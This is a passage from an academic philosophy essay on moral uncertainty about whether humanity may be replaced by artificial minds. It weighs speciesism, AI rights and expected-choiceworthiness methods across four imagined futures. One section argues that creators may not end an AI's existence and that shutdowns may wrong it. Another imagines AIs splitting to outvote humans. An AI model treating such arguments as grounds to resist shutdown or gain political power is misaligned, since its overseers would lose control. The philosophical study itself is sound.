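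This case is close to the choice about replacement, and it shows why someone might resist even a kind and competent successor. But Williams mainly argues that loyalty to one's species is a coherent ethical concept that people already use. He compares it with loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group, grants that people may argue about its merits, and acknowledges the lies and violence that often accompany such loyalties. His argument makes it reasonable to side with humanity, but it does not show that everyone has a duty to do so. Williams also suggests an alternative to all-out conflict: if humans and aliens were too different to live together, they might agree not to attack each other and live at a distance.

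### Whether species membership can ground a duty

In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Shelly Kagan (2016) also argues that Singer failed to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice, but his conclusion protects humans less than Williams's loyalty would. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, presents Kagan's criticism as a dilemma about Singer's principle that like interests deserve equal consideration. If interests are alike whenever they contribute equally to well-being, the principle seems false, because an innocent prisoner's suffering seems to matter more than the equal suffering of a prisoner who deserves punishment. If interests are alike only when they share every morally relevant feature, the principle is plausible, but Singer would have to assume that species is not such a feature.

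Kagan suggests that most people are not really speciesists. In a lecture reported in Practical Ethics' *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he gave the example of Superman, whom nobody thinks less important for belonging to another species. Kagan thinks most people give special weight to persons, meaning rational and self-conscious beings, and to beings who could have been persons. He calls this view modal personism. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, objects that Kagan's official definition leaves out beings who may still become persons. This seems to give an infant born without most of its brain a higher status than a healthy newborn. Widening the definition to cover potential persons could include dogs, if scientists learned to enhance their brains.

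Whichever definition is right, a rational and self-conscious artificial mind would be a person, so Kagan's view gives humans no higher status than such a mind. Someone could accept this and still believe in special obligations to humans. A parent can think that a stranger's child matters as much as their own and still owe more to their own. On the corresponding view about humans, which Jaquet calls indexical speciesism, humans have no higher status but owe one another special consideration because they belong to the same species. The Superman example does not refute this view, since people could agree that Superman matters as much as anyone and still owe more to other humans.

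The harder question is whether species membership resembles family in the relevant way. Jaquet argues that species is a merely biological property, like skin colour, and that such properties are irrelevant to how much consideration a being deserves. Family obligations do not seem to rest on biology alone, since adoptive parents have the same duties as other parents. Those duties seem to come from a history of care, dependence and commitment, which most humans do not share with one another. A closer comparison might be with fellow citizens, who often feel obliged to help strangers because they belong to the same continuing community.

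Grau replies to the charge that species is arbitrary by arguing that the "humanity" people care about is an everyday concept rather than a genetic category. This concept existed long before genetics and has values built into it. He discusses Savulescu's thought experiment in which half the population turns out to be made of silicon. Savulescu thinks people would not mind much, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau thinks it shows only that the biologist's concept doesn't matter, because people would still regard their silicon neighbours as human.

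This reply makes loyalty to humanity more plausible but makes it less clear who belongs to humanity. A genetic definition excludes artificial minds, but it is hard to see why anyone should owe something to a genome. The loyalty is easier to understand if humanity is a community that people recognise through shared life, but artificial minds who grew up among humans might come to belong to that community. The most defensible special obligation to humans may therefore be a stronger objection to replacement by alien and indifferent machines than to replacement by minds that humans had raised and loved.

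### Duties to humans and duties to humanity

Special obligations to individual humans do not obviously count against voluntary replacement. Parents must care for the children they have, but this doesn't oblige them to have more, or oblige those children to continue the family line. If humans freely decide to have no more children, caring for them may even involve respecting that decision. For a special obligation to make voluntary replacement wrong, we would have to owe it to humanity as something that continues while individual humans are born and die.

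In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, replacement by AI would end humanity, however impressive the successors were, and she thinks this would be no better than extinction without successors. She observes that many philosophers seem to value human achievements and abilities more than the species itself. On that view, uploads or AI systems that continued science, art and moral progress could continue humanity too. She rejects this conclusion, drawing on Williams's idea that it can matter to us that members of our own kind do these things.

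Her contractualist article treated voluntary replacement as at most a wrong to the people it distressed. The definition of humanity gives a reason to regret it even if it distressed nobody, but a reason for regret doesn't establish a duty to prevent it. When the last speakers of a language choose not to teach it to their children, something valuable disappears, and some of their relatives may feel betrayed. Yet few people would say that the speakers had an obligation to teach it, whatever the cost to the family. Someone who gives some credence to a duty to keep humanity going can still rank voluntary replacement below futures in which humans survive, as the special-obligations view in the example does.

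A duty to humanity would also require a population large and prosperous enough to keep culture and knowledge advancing, but perhaps not much more. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which people can preserve only by planting new trees, though they need not make it larger. Humans in the shared future could have enough children to sustain a flourishing civilisation, even though they would hold only 1% of all resources. The token communities that Shiller allows might not be enough. In Finneron-Burns's Last Man Standing case, a catastrophe leaves perhaps only one man and one woman, who can stay alive but cannot rebuild the population. On her definition, humanity is already over, although the species survives.

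### Artificial minds as holders of rights

Rights need not belong only to humans. Lazar attributes them to beings with sufficiently advanced rational and moral capacities. Lavazza and Vilaça note that people tend to give full moral status to autonomous humans who can feel and make decisions based on reasons. Artificial minds could have all of these traits.

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue for AI rights from two premises. The first is that one being deserves more moral consideration than another only if there is some relevant difference between them. The second is that some possible AIs do not differ from humans in any relevant respect. Those AIs would therefore deserve similar consideration. They think only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, so a mind's material matters only if it affects how that mind thinks, feels or relates to others. They also imagine replacing a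 human brain bit by bit with artificial parts that do the same work. If no single replacement takes away the person's rights, the wholly artificial person at the end has them too. The replacement argument assumes that consciousness would survive the process, which some philosophers doubt.

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creating a being does not give someone the right to end its existence. They describe someone who builds a robot with a fully human-like mind for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years, the owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead and tells the robot that it should be grateful for the time it had. They compare this with a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. The boy had eight happy years he wouldn't otherwise have had, but this obviously does not excuse his parents.

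Creating artificial minds would therefore change what a constraint forbids. Choosing a human future before any artificial minds exist wrongs none of them. But if humans had already created ten million and regretted it, destroying them to get the human future back would mean killing ten million innocent beings. The right to life that rules out forced replacement would rule this out too. Humans would still be allowed to stop creating new minds, refuse to sell land to existing ones and defend themselves against attack. An absolutist could not approve of killing innocent artificial minds even to prevent a larger number of human deaths.

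Shutting down an AI would not always kill it. If humans stored a mind and later restarted it unharmed, the pause might be more like general anaesthesia. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that if a mind split into five almost identical minds and one died ten minutes later, its death would be less tragic than that of a being who had never split. But they add that some AIs might have much longer lives ahead of them than humans do, which could make their deaths worse.

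Equal rights could also threaten human interests. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a mind that splits into a million before an election, casts a million votes and merges back into one. If every mind had one vote, such beings could outvote humans and take their property by law. Side constraints would protect humans from this theft, because on a view like Nozick's a majority has no more right to rob people than an individual has.

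Minds much more rational than humans need not have stronger rights, since a defender of equal rights can hold that every being above some threshold of rationality has the same status. Nozick suggests that if humans may eat less intelligent animals, much smarter visitors may eat humans. Williams makes the related point that meat-eaters could reply that what matters is how much animals understand, not how much less they understand than those who eat them.

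Humans may also have special obligations to AIs. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people would probably owe more to the AIs they create than to human strangers, because creators are responsible for their creations' existence and character. They compare this relationship to that of parents to their children or a god to its creatures. If they are right, someone who created artificial minds might owe them a fair share of the world's resources, and this duty could conflict with loyalty to humanity.

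### Restating constraints as agent-relative value

Constraints might look easier to compare with impartialism if they too were a matter of bringing about the best outcome. Philosophers call the attempt to restate them this way consequentializing. This makes value agent-relative, so an outcome in which *I* kill someone can be worse relative to me than one in which other people kill five. James Dreier argued that philosophers can represent a wide range of moral views this way, but Campbell Brown showed that this doesn't work for some views, including those that allow dilemmas in which every option is wrong. Portmore goes further in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, arguing that constraints fit better into a theory that judges acts by their outcomes than into the usual side-constraint view.

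A simple version gives each death a value of −1 and subtracts a penalty, *p*, for each innocent person the agent kills. Killing one person to prevent five killings then has a value of −1 − *p* for the agent, and refusing has a value of −5, so refusing is better if *p* is greater than 4. If the killing would prevent *n* others, refusing is better only if *p* is greater than *n* − 1. No finite penalty can therefore represent a constraint that holds however many killings would be prevented. A later section considers whether an infinite penalty could.

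The restatement must also account for an agent's own future acts. Most believers in constraints think that someone may not kill one person today even to stop themselves from killing two tomorrow. Under the simple formula, killing today is better, because it incurs one penalty instead of two. To avoid this result, value would have to be relative to the time of the choice as well as to the agent.

The four futures show what remains unsettled. Suppose someone accepts the impartialist scores but subtracts a penalty from the 100 points for forced replacement.

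| Penalty | Forced replacement after the penalty | Compared with the shared future (99) | Compared with the human future (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Worse | Better |
| 91 | 9 | Worse | Worse |
| 1,000,000 | −999,900 | Worse | Worse |

A penalty of 50 is too small, because it would permit forced replacement if the human future were the only alternative. Any penalty above 90 gives the right verdict in both comparisons. Even then, the scores go further than the rights view, because they make the shared future far better than the human future, while the rights view implies only that both are permissible.

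Lazar says that the numbers in decision theory are only a way to compare outcomes and that the choice of unit does not matter. This causes no problem within a single theory, but the unit does matter when someone has to weigh that theory against another. Penalties of 91 and 1,000,000 forbid the same acts in this example, and the rights view gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

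## Why a prohibition and a sum of value do not share a scale

Penalties of 91 and 1,000,000 forbid the same acts when every result is certain, but they allow different risks. Suppose the decision-maker can choose the human future for certain or take a gamble that leads to either the shared future or a forced replacement for which the decision-maker is responsible. The gamble is better if the chance of forced replacement is below about 99% with a penalty of 91, or below about 1 in 11,000 with a penalty of 1,000,000.

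A rights view that specified which risks are acceptable would therefore narrow the range of possible penalties, but the view in the example doesn't specify them. Specifying them would help only because the penalty is subtracted from the impartialist's scores. A defender of rights who rejects those scores has no reason to measure a killing in the impartialist's units.

### Missing magnitudes and missing units

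MacAskill and colleagues distinguish two problems. The first is the problem of merely ordinal theories. A theory might rank murder as worse than lying without determining whether the gap between them is larger than the gap between lying and telling the truth. The second is the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, which can arise even when every theory has magnitudes, because the size of a gap on one theory may not be comparable with the size of a gap on another.

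MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the second problem with the choice to kill one person to save fifty. A rights-based theory forbids the killing and utilitarianism requires it. They find no intuitive answer to which theory has more at stake, and they think that without one it is hard to see how anyone could work it out. A utilitarian can say that refusing to kill results in 49 more deaths. A defender of rights might say that the killing is a hundred times as bad as breaking a solemn promise. Neither statement establishes whether the killing is worse than the loss of 49 lives.

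*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* calls the lack of a common unit the "easy" problem and the lack of magnitudes the "hard" one. Without a common unit, averaging two theories is like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Without magnitudes, there is no quantity to convert, only a rank such as "third place", which can't be multiplied by a probability. MacAskill and colleagues report that the philosopher John Broome called even the easy problem "devastating" for accounts of moral uncertainty, and that Derek Parfit called it "fatal".

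Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, divides the easy problem further, into the Reference Problem and the Scale Problem. The Reference Problem arises when theories disagree about what makes an act choiceworthy, so neither theory describes its values in the other's terms. The Scale Problem can arise even when theories agree on this. For example, two versions of the view that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people may differ only in how much more, yet neither version determines how to line up their numbers. Aggregative impartialism and a theory of rights face both problems.

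### The structures a theory can have

Tarsney argues in *Vive la Différence?* that moral theories can differ in structure more than the usual contrast between rankings and quantities suggests. The table shows how five of the structures he discusses could apply to the four futures.

| Structure | What the theory provides | Application to the four futures |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | A division into permissible and impermissible options | Rights view: forced replacement is impermissible and the rest are permissible |
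| Ordinal | A ranking without distances | Special-obligations view: human future, shared future, voluntary replacement, forced replacement |
| Interval-scale | Relative sizes of differences, with an arbitrary unit and zero point | Aggregative impartialism: forced replacement 100, shared future 99, voluntary replacement 90, human future 10 |
| Lexicographic | Two values for each option, where any difference in the first outranks every difference in the second | Rights first, impartial value second: forced replacement (−1, 100), shared future (0, 99), voluntary replacement (0, 90), human future (0, 10) |
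| Infinite | Values larger or smaller than any ordinary number | Absolute ban: forced replacement is worth minus infinity |

Tarsney's example of a binary theory is an extreme libertarianism in which morality consists entirely of side constraints and all acts that respect them are equally good. Makins mentions the Ten Commandments, which assign no numerical values to acts, such as 10 points for remembering the Sabbath or −50 for coveting a neighbour's wife.

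The unit and zero point of an interval scale are arbitrary. Halving the impartialist scores and adding 5 turns 100, 99, 90 and 10 into 55, 54.5, 50 and 10. The gap between the human and shared futures is still 89 times the gap between the shared future and forced replacement. But forced replacement now scores 5.5 times as much as the human future instead of 10 times, so ratios between scores are meaningless on an interval scale. They are meaningful on a ratio scale, which has a natural zero. Total welfare arguably has a natural zero, since a world can contain no welfare at all, but comparing differences requires only an interval scale.

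The lexicographic and infinite rows show how an absolutist could develop the rights view. The lexicographic theory ranks options first by whether they violate a constraint, and by impartial value only when they tie on that. It puts the shared future first, then voluntary replacement, then the human future, and forced replacement last despite its score of 100. This goes beyond the rights view in the example. In Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority*, one requirement has lexical priority over another if people must uphold it no matter how many violations of the other result.

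A value of minus infinity has a similar effect but can erase distinctions that an absolutist may want to keep. If there is only one such value, killing one person is as bad as killing a million. Number systems with infinities of different sizes would avoid this result, and Tarsney counts theories that use them as having another structure.

He also doubts that common-sense morality fits any single row. People make precise comparisons when choosing whether to give the same medicine to ten patients or twenty, and only rough ones between works of art. But they don't treat punishing an innocent person as just a very large harm to be weighed against benefits. A person's beliefs about humanity's future are probably just as mixed.

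### How choices between risks produce a scale

A ranking shows which options are better but not by how much, so it cannot be used to average their values. Suppose we assign the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the special-obligations view's four options, from best to worst. A coin toss between the human future (4) and forced replacement (1) then averages 2.5, less than the 3 for a certain shared future. The values 100, 3, 2 and 1 fit the same ranking equally well, but with them the coin toss averages 50.5 and looks far better than the shared future.

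John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to use preferences between gambles to measure how far apart options are in value, which a ranking alone does not show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates their method with someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as places to visit. Suppose this person is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. On a scale where Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok is then worth 0.75.

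The same method works for a moral theory that ranks risky acts. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a utilitarianism on which saving one person for certain is as good as a 50% chance of saving two others. On that theory, the step in value from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from saving one to saving two. In the four futures, the impartialist should be indifferent between a certain shared future and a gamble with an 89/90 chance of forced replacement and a 1/90 chance of the human future. For certain voluntary replacement, the equivalent gamble has an 8/9 chance of forced replacement and a 1/9 chance of the human future. These two probabilities of forced replacement determine the impartialist scores, apart from their unit and zero point.

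The method requires the ranking to satisfy four conditions, known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- *Independence*: if one option is at least as good as another, this remains true when each is combined in a lottery with the same third option at the same probability.
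- *Continuity*: if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number such that better gambles always have higher averages. These numbers form an interval scale, since only the unit and the zero point can be chosen freely.

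Many moral theories may not satisfy these axioms. MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories built to match common sense can reproduce the choices in the Allais paradox, which violate independence. Most people would take a certain $2,400 over a lottery with 100 tickets, of which 66 pay $2,400, 33 pay $2,500 and one pays nothing. But many of them would also take a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. The only difference is that the 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under either option now pay nothing under either, and if independence holds, this should not change the choice. A moral theory that gave special weight to certainty could treat rescues in the same way, and this method would not produce an interval scale from its rankings.

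### Why an absolute prohibition breaks the continuity axiom

Suppose the shared future requires machines to clear land that humans have willingly sold. The decision-maker must start the machines, which have a small probability, *p*, of killing an innocent person. The human future involves no such risk. On the lexicographic theory, the human future is worth (0, 10). The shared future is worth (0, 99) if nobody dies and about (−1, 99) if the machines kill someone. Averaging each number in the pair separately gives the shared future an expected value of (−*p*, 99).

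If *p* is one in ten, the human future is better, because 0 is greater than −0.1 and the second values don't matter. The same is true if *p* is one in a billion. But if *p* is exactly zero, the first values tie, and the shared future is better because its second value is 99 and the human future's is 10. Continuity requires some probability at which the two futures are equally good, but there is none. With a finite penalty of 1,000,000 for the killing, they would be equally good when *p* is about 1 in 11,000.

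The lottery method cannot measure how bad killing is to an absolutist who thinks it is not worth risking at any probability, because any finite number would make it worth risking at a low enough one. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics violates continuity, and they also suggest that it is merely ordinal. These are different properties, since the lexicographic theory also violates continuity but still implies that the gap between the human and shared futures is much larger than the gap between voluntary replacement and the shared future.

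Whether or not it is irrational to violate continuity, people may do so less often than they think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people think they would never risk their lives for $10, though they would cross a street, which carries a small risk of death, to pick up a $10 note they had dropped. An absolutist can reply that risking one's own life is different from risking someone else's, but few absolutists would forbid driving, which risks other people's lives on every trip.

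*Continuity and catastrophic risk* argues that accepting continuity in easy cases, where nothing terrible can happen, and rejecting it only for catastrophes conflicts with transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs. An absolutist must therefore give up one of these principles or reject continuity even in some easy cases.

Absolutists do not have to reject all risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral uncertainty describes a version of absolutism that satisfies continuity by capping benefits. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100, however many people are saved, and that killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Killing someone for certain is then never justified, but a risk of up to 10% of killing someone can be, if enough lives depend on it. The earlier argument that no finite penalty could represent an absolute constraint depended on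 the benefits of killing being unlimited. In the four futures, no score is above 100, so a penalty of 91 was enough.

On the limited view, each further life saved must eventually add less value than the one before, which an aggregative impartialist would deny. The view is also absolute only about killings that are certain or fairly likely. Some absolutists will consider this a sensible clarification of their position, and others will think it abandons it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories giving some reasons infinitely greater weight than others risk making absurd demands when nobody can be sure which reasons apply. Smith thinks an enriched decision theory can represent lexical priority without these problems.

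### Attempts to find a common unit

Even if every theory had an interval scale, the theories would still lack a common unit. If two people both place the value of a trip to Bangkok three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, they will make the same choices between lotteries over these trips, although one might long to visit Cardiff and the other might consider it only the least bad option.

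One way to compare two moral theories is to look for something they value in the same way. Someone who is sure that welfare matters but unsure whether beauty does can reasonably give a unit of welfare the same value whether or not beauty matters. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* proposes that some classes of theories share enough principles for such comparisons, even if others do not.

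For a milder theory of rights, this approach might answer the question about killing one to save fifty. Suppose the theory permits killing an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others, and counts each life saved as one unit when nobody's rights are at issue. The killing then counts as about −1,000. On the rights theory, killing one to save fifty is about 950 units worse than refusing, while on utilitarianism it is 49 units better, so about 19 times as much is at stake on the rights theory. This calculation assumes that a saved life is worth the same on both theories. They may agree that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one and still differ in how much saving one matters.

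An absolutist who refuses all risk has no such threshold of 1,000, so the calculation gives no finite answer. The calculation cannot start for the rights view in the four futures, because that view permits the shared future and the human future without comparing them. This leaves no difference in value that is measured on both the rights view and aggregative impartialism.

Another proposal is that all moral theories share a single scale of choiceworthiness and disagree only about where acts belong on it. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* reports that MacAskill compares choiceworthiness to electric charge, which physicists can measure in different units without changing the charge itself. A shared scale would guarantee that comparisons between theories make sense, but it seems to allow two theories that agree about every act and every risk, even though one treats everything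 as a thousand times more important than the other does. It is hard to imagine what evidence could favor one of these theories over the other.

Another approach rescales each theory to give the theories equal influence. In Lockhart's version, the gap between the best and worst available options becomes the same size for every theory. If all four futures are available, the impartialist's gap before rescaling is the 90 points between forced replacement and the human future. If the only options are voluntary replacement and the shared future, the gap is only 9 points, but it gets the same weight.

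Makins suggests asking how much one would want each option if a moral theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. People can answer this even about the Ten Commandments, and their answers share a scale because they all describe one person's desires. But two people with the same moral credences might then have to choose differently because one of them cares less about rights. That seems acceptable in a theory of rational choice, which is what Makins offers, but it doesn't establish whether more is at stake in killing one person to save fifty according to a rights theory or according to utilitarianism.

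### Whether any moral theory is merely ordinal

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* suggests that it may never be rational to give any credence to a merely ordinal theory, which ranks options without specifying how much better one is than another. Suppose the options are to donate $5,000 to a malaria charity, donate $4,999 or bomb a school. An ordinal theory would rank them in that order, but it could not imply that the bombing is much worse than the smaller donation while the smaller donation is only slightly worse than the larger, a result the article describes as absurd.

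The objection also applies to the special-obligations view. Someone loyal to humanity would surely think that the step from voluntary to forced replacement matters more than losing a single acre to artificial minds, but might have no idea whether it matters twice or ten times as much as the step from the shared future to voluntary replacement. The article proposes to represent views like this with ranges instead of exact numbers. Chile's latitude, for example, is best given as a range from 17 to 56 degrees south, because no single number is correct. An actual special-obligations view is probably imprecise in this way. But ranges would not make the view easy to weigh against impartialism, since a theory that provides very little information about magnitudes would have ranges too wide to settle most choices.

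### What every moral theory must supply

Tarsney considers two hypotheses about the minimum a moral theory must provide. According to Universal Binary Structure, its essential task is to divide the available options into permissible and impermissible ones, and it may have any further structure that lets it do so. He finds this plausible because moral theories are meant to guide choices, so someone certain of a theory should be able to work out from it what to do. According to Universal Ordinal Structure, the essential task is to rank the options.

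These hypotheses are closely related. A ranking can become a division if only the top options count as permissible, and a division can be treated as a ranking with two levels. They clearly conflict only if a ranking must allow for many levels, or must stay the same whatever other options are available. Tarsney does not choose between the two hypotheses.

Both conversions can change a theory's verdicts. If the rights view becomes a ranking, the human future and the shared future tie for first, but a defender of rights may have no opinion about which is better. If the special-obligations view becomes a division between permissible and impermissible futures, only the human future is permissible, but someone loyal to humanity might think the shared future regrettable but not wrong. If aggregative impartialism becomes such a division, only forced replacement is permissible. The other two are both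 impermissible, even though the shared future falls short by one point and the human future by 90.

Tarsney examines three ways to combine theories whose structures differ. *Structural enrichment* adds structure to the sparser theories, for example by using the Borda rule to turn rankings into numbers. *Structural depletion* ignores any structure that some of the theories lack. *Multi-stage aggregation* first combines theories of a similar kind by a method that suits them, then combines the results with the remaining theories. Tarsney finds serious drawbacks in all three and tentatively defends multi-stage aggregation as the least bad.

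## Expected choiceworthiness and the question of a veto

The best-known method for acting under moral uncertainty needs something that many moral theories lack: a number for every option, on a scale that all the theories share. Where such numbers exist, an option's expected choiceworthiness is the average of its scores on the different theories, counting each theory in proportion to one's credence in it:

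EC(*A*) = *p*₁ × *C*₁(*A*) + *p*₂ × *C*₂(*A*) + … + *p*ₙ × *C*ₙ(*A*)

Here *p*₁ is the credence in the first theory and *C*₁(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* on that theory. MacAskill and colleagues hold that when people can work out this average, they should choose an option that maximizes it.

Makins gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give the money to either a malaria charity or close relatives. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view, on which the charity scores 1,000 and the relatives 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a view with special obligations to family, on which the charity scores 40 and the relatives 60. The charity's average is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the relatives' average is 40. The method favours the charity because far more is at stake on the impartial view, even though the winner thinks the family-centred view is more likely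 to be true.

### The analogy with factual uncertainty

Kaczmarek and Lloyd's *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options* sets out an important argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Its first premise is that people should handle moral uncertainty in the same way as uncertainty about facts. Its second is that the right way to handle uncertainty about facts is to maximize expected value. A well-known case supports the second premise. A hundred miners are together in one of two shafts of a flooding mine, and a rescuer thinks each shaft equally likely. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills everyone, and if neither is blocked, ten miners die. The expected number of survivors is 50 for blocking either shaft and 90 for blocking neither. Few people deny that the rescuer should block neither, even though one of the other options is certain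 to save more people.

MacAskill and colleagues support the premise that factual and moral uncertainty call for the same treatment with the case of Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that eating a person would be wrong, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her uncertainty is about what chickens can experience or about which capacities make something a person. If factual and moral uncertainty required different methods, she might have to do a lot of work to identify which kind she had before she could decide.

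It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths are necessary, just as it does for the digits of π, which are also necessary. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th digit should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7.

People who believe in rights have more reason to doubt the premise about expected value. Lazar, himself a deontologist, rejects the most common argument for it, that maximizing expected utility produces the most utility in the long run. If the ends do not always justify the means, a deontologist cannot adopt a decision rule just because of its long-run results. The argument would be weak here anyway, because the choice to replace humanity would not be repeated enough times for the results to average out.

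Another argument, from Graham Oddie and Peter Milne, assumes that an extra 0.01 of probability matters equally whether it raises the chance of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. An absolutist might deny this and hold that going from no risk of killing to some risk matters more than any later increase. MacAskill and colleagues allow for such doubts, since they would use a risk-averse rule for moral uncertainty if it turned out to be right for factual uncertainty. The analogy between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore gives better support to treating them alike than to taking averages.

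### The constraint as an infinite penalty

According to absolutism, no benefit could justify forced replacement. The most natural way to put this into the formula is to give forced replacement a score of minus infinity on the rights view and give the other three futures 0. Suppose someone has a credence of one in a million in this absolutist view and gives all the rest to aggregative impartialism. The averages are then:

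- Forced replacement: 0.999999 × 100 + 0.000001 × (−∞) = −∞
- Shared future: 0.999999 × 99 + 0.000001 × 0 ≈ 99

If the prohibition assigns forced replacement an infinite penalty, the expected penalty is still infinite at a credence of one in a million. Lowering the credence to one in a trillion would change nothing, and neither would raising the impartialist's score for forced replacement from 100 to any other finite number. In this strict form of the veto, any credence above zero in the prohibition rules out forced replacement.

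Many people would welcome that result. MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a less dramatic case, in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids every lie. On utilitarianism, saving the ten is worth 10 and the harm subtracts 0.01, so lying scores 9.99. If lying scores minus infinity on the absolutist theory, Doug must let ten people die because of a view he is almost sure is false, which MacAskill and colleagues consider absurd.

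If killing and lying both carry infinite penalties, the calculation no longer reflects how much worse killing is. That difference therefore can't justify keeping the veto against killing while rejecting the one against lying. A ban on white lies has the same power as a ban on mass killing over anyone who gives both some credence. Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to live as a believer. MacAskill and colleagues quote Brian Weatherson's complaint about philosophers who similarly think that a non-zero chance of being right is enough to make everyone act as if they were right. They share Weatherson's suspicion of such arguments, but blame them on careless uses of their method.

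### Opposing absolute duties

The philosopher Jacob Ross, who first raised this problem, suggested two replies. One is to accept the conclusion, however counterintuitive it seems. The other is that Doug's credences are mistaken, because it is irrational to give such an extreme theory more than an infinitesimal credence (one above zero but below every ordinary positive number).

MacAskill and colleagues think absolutism is false but consider it overconfident to give it zero or infinitesimal credence. On the standard understanding, people with zero credence in a theory are certain that no evidence could ever change their minds. Yet it is easy to imagine evidence that could, such as all of one's intellectual peers accepting absolutism after long reflection. Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe were absolutists on some readings of their work, and their testimony should count for something.

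Doug can't simply accept the conclusion, because it isn't stable. He should also give some credence to a view on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten people die. Telling the truth then has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity as well, and the tie gives him no guidance. He should also have some credence in views on which each option is infinitely right. An option with some chance of plus infinity and some chance of minus infinity has no expected choiceworthiness, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this problem arises in every choice a real person faces, and that it "simply breaks" their method.

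All four futures have the same problem. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in an absolute ban on killing humans might also have a credence of 0.001 in an absolute duty to create blissful minds when one can. The human future would then score minus infinity too. If artificial minds already existed and had a right to life, an absolute ban on killing them would also rule out any human future that required destroying them. The shared future breaks none of these duties, but anyone who looks hard enough will find an absolute duty against it to which they give some credence, such as a religious duty never to hand over an Earth that God entrusted to humankind.

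One repair is to subtract each option's chance of being infinitely bad from its chance of being infinitely good, and choose the option with the highest result. On the credences above, the human future would beat forced replacement, because its chance of being infinitely bad is 0.001, compared with 0.1 for forced replacement. The shared future would win if its chance were even smaller. Under this rule, the ban on killing humans would lose its unconditional veto and would win only if it were more credible than the absolute duties on the other side.

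Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, finds the repair intolerable because it ignores everything finite. Someone following it would turn down a guaranteed, astronomically large good for a tiny chance of an infinite one, even if the gamble would almost certainly cause enormous suffering. Baker also considers surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that can be added and subtracted without contradiction. These would make the averages well defined, but a small credence in an infinite value would still outweigh everything finite. People who took this seriously would have to search for theories with ever larger infinities, and Baker expects the search to lead out of philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism.

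MacAskill and colleagues' main defence is that the problem also arises from uncertainty about facts, since nobody should be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty as well, though they know of no wholly satisfactory one. They also suggest that absolutism may only rank options, in which case it has no infinite score to put into the formula.

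### Changing what the theories agree on

Doug's infinite penalty depends on assuming that saving a life has the same value on utilitarianism and absolutism. A lie must then be infinitely bad on absolutism by utilitarian standards. But one could instead assume that a lie is equally bad on both theories, in which case saving a life has only infinitesimal value on absolutism, enough to break a tie between options that involve the same number of lies.

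MacAskill and colleagues represent both possibilities with pairs of numbers. They compare the pairs by their first numbers and use the second numbers only to break ties.

| Theory | Score for lying | Score for telling the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, agreeing on the value of a life | (0, 9.9) | (0, 0) |
| Utilitarianism, agreeing on the wrong of lying | (99, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Absolutism | (−1, 10) | (0, 0) |

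The figure of 99 assumes that the lie does a tenth as much harm as a death. If the lie costs 1, then ten lives are worth 100, and lying comes out 99 ahead. (With the smaller harm of 0.01 in the original description of the case, it would come out 999 ahead.)

Doug can divide his credence in utilitarianism between the two versions. Lying is then the better option if his credence in the version that agrees on lying is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. With 1% in absolutism, he needs only slightly more than 0.01% in that version. MacAskill and colleagues find agreement on the value of a life more plausible, but they are not certain of it, and the argument works even with only a little doubt.

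This defeats the veto, but the way it does so should trouble anyone who disliked the veto. Doug reaches the sensible verdict because one extreme theory happens to outweigh another. These two theories have a combined credence of about 1%, yet they decide the outcome, and the version of utilitarianism he finds most credible can only break ties between them.

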